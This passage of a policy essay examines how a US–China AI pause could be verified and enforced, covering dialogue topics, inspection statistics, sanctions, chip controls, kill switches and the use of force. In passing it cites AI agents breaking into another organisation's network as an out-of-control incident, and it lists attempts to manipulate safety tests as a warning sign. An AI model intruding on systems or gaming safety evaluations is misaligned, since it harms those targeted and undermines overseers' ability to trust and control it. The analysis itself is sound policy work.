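The two governments described the dialogue differently. Washington said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, according to Reuters, and its own statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could matter because an agreement limited to superintelligence might not cover today's systems, while one on AI in general could. The parties would have to settle the scope before they could write a cap.

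By the time of the Shenzhen summit in November, the dialogue covered three main subjects. None of them required either country to slow down:

- The incident channel would let one government warn the other about an AI system that was out of control. Suppose agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington could explain that it had not ordered an attack, and the two sides could work together to stop it.
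- Exchanges on testing could help both countries measure dangerous abilities in the same way. They would need something similar if they ever agreed to stop training when a model failed a safety test.
- Human control of military decisions follows on from the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. A country could comply fully while training the largest model in history.

These subjects were probably easier to agree on because they require little verification. Each government decides what to report through the incident channel and which test results to share. If one government conceals a project, the other has no right to inspect its data centers.

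### A first step, or a replacement for limits?

Supporters of the dialogue can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link in June 1963 and signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. Officials who talk regularly also learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. American and Chinese experts who had compared safety tests for a year would be better prepared to negotiate a limit than people who had never met.

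The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union did not produce the test ban treaty signed later that year. The two countries had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given both a strong reason to finish. They did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, and they built many more in the meantime. If AI diplomacy also took nine years to get from a hotline to a limit, the limit would probably come too late to stop the systems that worry supporters of a pause.

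Critics could argue that the dialogue replaces limits. A president under pressure to slow AI can cite the incident channel as evidence that he is acting. The channel might also make the race feel safer, because each side could expect a warning if something went wrong.

This is a reasonable worry for the future, but it doesn't explain why there are no limits now. The United States had rejected global governance a year before the dialogue began, and China had not offered a cap for the talks to displace. The two governments probably chose these subjects because they were unwilling to discuss a halt.

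The dialogue would look much more like a first step if the two countries began exchanging information they could check. They could, for example, notify each other of training runs above an agreed size, or trade lists of their large data centers and let inspectors visit a few. Neither measure would stop any development, so both governments could try either one without agreeing to a pause. Each would also learn how much access the other would allow, which Sacks takes for granted.

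## What could be done about a violation?

The parties to a pause could demand an explanation from a suspected offender, send inspectors, impose sanctions, stop selling it chips, resume their own AI development or, at the extreme, attack its data centers. Most of these measures work best against companies and smaller states. Against the United States or China, the most credible penalty is probably for the other country to resume AI development, which would end the pause.

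### Who decides that a state has cheated?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains a detailed procedure for responding to violations. Its Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would take most of the decisions by consensus.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a suspicion | Any party | None |
| Explaining the activity | The accused state | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to explain |
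| Inspecting the site | Executive Council | Access within 24 hours of the decision |
| Finding a violation | Executive Council | None |
| Calling for sanctions, more monitoring or surrender of chips | Executive Council | None |
| Sabotage, seizure or attack | Any party, with a council review | None |

The consensus rule lets the United States and China each block inspections on their own territory, which no single state can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A refusal would look suspicious, but it wouldn't prove a violation, because the building might house secret military work unrelated to AI training. The accused state must also approve the individual inspectors, although the parties would prepare lists of acceptable people in advance.

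The draft's deadlines are short for arms control. It gives a state up to five days to answer a question like this, while the chemical convention allows up to ten. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, suggests about 72 hours for reporting AI incidents, in line with aviation and nuclear power. But if the accused state used all its time, inspectors might arrive six days after the first question even if the council decided at once, and ten thousand chips could finish a forbidden run in three days.

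Under the draft, any unauthorised training above its limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to prove that the training took place, not what the developer was trying to build.

### How often is a flagged site innocent?

In a hypothetical case, investigators screen 10,000 suspect sites, 100 of which are covert AI projects. Their test catches 80% of the covert projects and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. It therefore flags 80 covert projects and 495 innocent sites, so only about 14% of the flagged sites are covert. Most of the alarms are false, even though the test is fairly accurate, because innocent sites far outnumber covert ones.

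| Sites flagged by | Covert | Innocent | Chance that a flagged site is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Two independent tests | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Three independent tests | 51 | 1 | 98% |

A second test helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first test's. A power meter and an interview with an electrician would probably meet this condition, but two power meters would not. Requiring more tests to agree also lets more cheats escape. If investigators acted only on sites that two tests had flagged, they would miss 36 of the 100 covert projects.

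Visiting every flagged site would settle many cases, but the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country unless the council changes that limit. If all the sites were in one country, inspectors would need 29 years to visit the 575 that the first test flagged, and more than four years for the 89 that both tests flagged.

Governments can also reason correctly from the same alarm and reach different conclusions, because they start with different assumptions about how common covert sites are. A suspicious rival might assume that 5% of the sites are covert, which would give a site flagged by one test a 46% chance of being covert. An ally of the accused might assume 0.1%, which would put the chance below 2%.

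How sure a government needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 14% chance of a violation is enough to justify asking about a site and probably inspecting it. At 72%, an airstrike would still hit a compliant site more than one time in four. The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for an attack, but defines neither phrase.

Waiting for more evidence is often sensible, though it uses up the time in which a response would still help. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States did not leave the treaty until 2019.

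### What can the others do?

Inspections can be less reliable if penalties are more certain or more severe. In Gan's model, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, but only if the other side always responds. If it responded only half the time, inspectors would need a 64% chance. If it always responded and the cheat lost twice as much when caught, 19% would be enough.

The main options differ in what they require and how fast they work. The speeds below are rough estimates.

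| Measure | What it requires | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | A government that wants to stop the project | Days | No use against the government's own project |
| Sanctions | Countries whose trade the offender needs | Months to years | Retaliation |
| Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Weeks to years | Deadlock |
| Supply cut-off | Cooperation among the main suppliers | Immediate for new chips, years for existing ones | Retaliation and new suppliers |
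| Keys to each other's data centers | Locks that a state can't remove | Minutes to weeks | Blackmail, error or hacking |
| Resuming development | Chips and staff ready to restart | Weeks to months | A race |
| Force | A known target | Hours to weeks | War |

### Laws, sanctions and supply cut-offs

A company acting against its government's wishes is the easiest offender to stop, because police can enter the building and officials can cut the power. The draft requires each party to set up an agency that can punish forbidden research, and it cites the fines and prison terms for disclosing nuclear secrets in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It also suggests that the parties consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity under the statute of the International Criminal Court, to which the United States, China and Russia do not belong.

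If the government runs or protects the project, other states can restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, recommends a system modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. She used to chair its risk group. Expert panels would judge whether companies and states met agreed criteria. Those that did would gain market access and cooperation, while the others would face rising costs. She says the FATF changed behaviour without a treaty that would have taken decades to ratify, though she calls it far from perfect.

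A much harsher commentary in Coda Story calls the FATF's structure and techniques flawed, perhaps irreparably. The writer objects to its threat to blacklist Papua New Guinea, which the writer does not consider the real problem. A pause would face a similar difficulty. Trade sanctions could put pressure on small countries, which can't afford to lose the American or Chinese market, but few countries can afford to impose them on the United States or China.

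Cutting off chips and chipmaking tools would target AI development more directly, and the United States is already organising many of the suppliers for other reasons. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that the Netherlands, home of the toolmaker ASML, was expected to sign the following week. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, was not among the ten signatories. Also on 15 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips in third countries (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

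These controls weaken a later threat to cut China off from AI chips, because China would have less to lose. Such a threat deters only a country that would otherwise get the chips. Members of the draft agreement could normally buy AI chips from each other, so a violator would have something to lose.

Even if an offender could get no new chips, it would still have its existing ones, which typically stay in use for a few years. Chinese models have made major advances despite American-led restrictions, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

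China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths. According to JNS's *Does China’s world AI coalition change the global order?*, China has about 60% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its refining capacity, and in January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of rare earths with military uses after a dispute over Taiwan. Withholding rare earths would also be one of China's few ways to punish an American violation.

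### What happened with Iran and North Korea

The UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. Either decision needs the votes of nine of its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The United States, China and Russia are permanent members, so each can block action against itself or an ally.

Iran's case shows how slow this route can be even when no permanent member uses its veto. The world learned of a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council first imposed sanctions that December, more than four years after the plant was revealed.

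Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, and most UN sanctions ended. The negotiators included a way around the veto, known as snapback. If a participant formally complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, and a permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China called the move invalid.

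A pause agreement could have penalties that start automatically unless the parties agree to cancel them. The United States and China would have to accept in advance a penalty that neither could block alone. They would also have to apply it after a violation, which no voting rule can guarantee.

In 1993, after the IAEA demanded to inspect suspected plutonium work, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It changed its mind before the notice period ended, but withdrew in January 2003. Finke notes that many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within days, with China and Russia in favour. North Korea had carried out five more tests by 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

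Iran had still not tested a nuclear weapon when UN sanctions returned, so prolonged pressure may have slowed its program. But both disputes lasted decades, while a covert AI project might need only months to catch up.

### Holding each other's keys

Some designs would let states stop each other's chips without a vote. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that the United States or China could use to permanently shut down the other's large clusters. Alternatively, new chips could require regular approval from several states to keep running. The parties could also build important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement.

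If chips needed regular approval to keep running, a state wouldn't have to prove a violation before acting, because it could decline to renew. Renewals would have to be frequent, though. If they were 30 days apart, 10,000 H100s could do about 10²⁵ FLOP between them, ten times the draft's limit. To keep that site below the limit, the chips would need a new approval about every three days. A dispute or a technical fault could then shut down ordinary services that depend on AI, and a hostile government could threaten to withhold approval over an unrelated issue.

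The locks would have to withstand years of tampering by a state that holds the chips, and they wouldn't affect hidden chips made without them. Finke hopes for such technology but assumes it won't be available. Without it, he expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

As another safeguard, Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 designing AI systems to refuse work that would break an international agreement. They thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

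### Resuming development or using force

Either great power could respond to cheating by restarting its own program, without needing votes or allies. To do so, it would have to keep chips, staff and data ready, which a strict pause would make harder. As in Gan's model, the threat to restart is also less believable if the government making it thinks a race could be catastrophic. A partial restart might preserve some of the agreement, but the other side could easily mistake it for a full restart.

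The draft would allow force as a last resort. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, a party could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party would first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government.

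The council must approve an inspection beforehand but reviews an attack only after it has begun. If the United States or China were the attacker, it could presumably veto a finding against itself. The draft bases the right to attack on self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would not accept a training run as one.

The paper cites precedents that also show the risks of military action. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA the following month, so inspectors could learn less about the surviving nuclear material. The paper also describes the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as an effort to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed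 its chemical stockpile in 1991.

Attacks would be far more dangerous between nuclear powers. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China bombing the other's data centers on doubtful evidence. An attack might also come too late if the owner had already copied the model elsewhere.

### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

Trump's adviser David Sacks said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) agrees that the two countries lack trust and accepts that perfect verification is impossible. But she argues that an agreement only has to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

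She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit. Examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual jumps in computing use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, specified development steps would slow or stop. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, similarly wants the two governments to define the "genuine security threat" that would lead them to slow down.

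Agreeing on triggers early would avoid some arguments about what counts as a danger. But governments would still argue about whether a trigger had occurred, and most triggers would occur inside companies, where a rival can't see them. The proposal also relies on penalties that the two strongest countries are best able to withstand. It is a more convincing answer to Sacks's claim that a deal needs trust than to his claim that nobody can verify one.

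### Leaving the agreement, or never joining

A state that wants to resume development may prefer to withdraw from the agreement legally. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows this on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten the country's supreme interests. During that year, the state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. Other states could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they found, and a great power would probably refuse them.

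Finke's terms would be much easier to accept. The agreement would last five years, with a possible two-year extension, and a country could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states. Finke would drop the right to leave if no country outside the agreement could catch up.

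A country that never joined has broken no promise, so the parties could not accuse it of a violation. For example, India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. The draft therefore offers outsiders access to AI chips if they join and denies them chips and chipmaking equipment if they don't. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, though the parties could stop that too.

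This pressure would be strong if the United States and China applied it together, because an outsider would have few other suppliers. If they stopped cooperating, each could supply its own partners. China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with about 29 founding members, and JNS names Kazakhstan as the only country hedging between that organization and the American-led supply coalition. Russia, a member of the Chinese organization, would be the hardest outsider to deal with. It has little AI computing power, so a joint cut-off could hold it back for years, but it can veto UN sanctions, and its nuclear weapons make attacking it far too dangerous.
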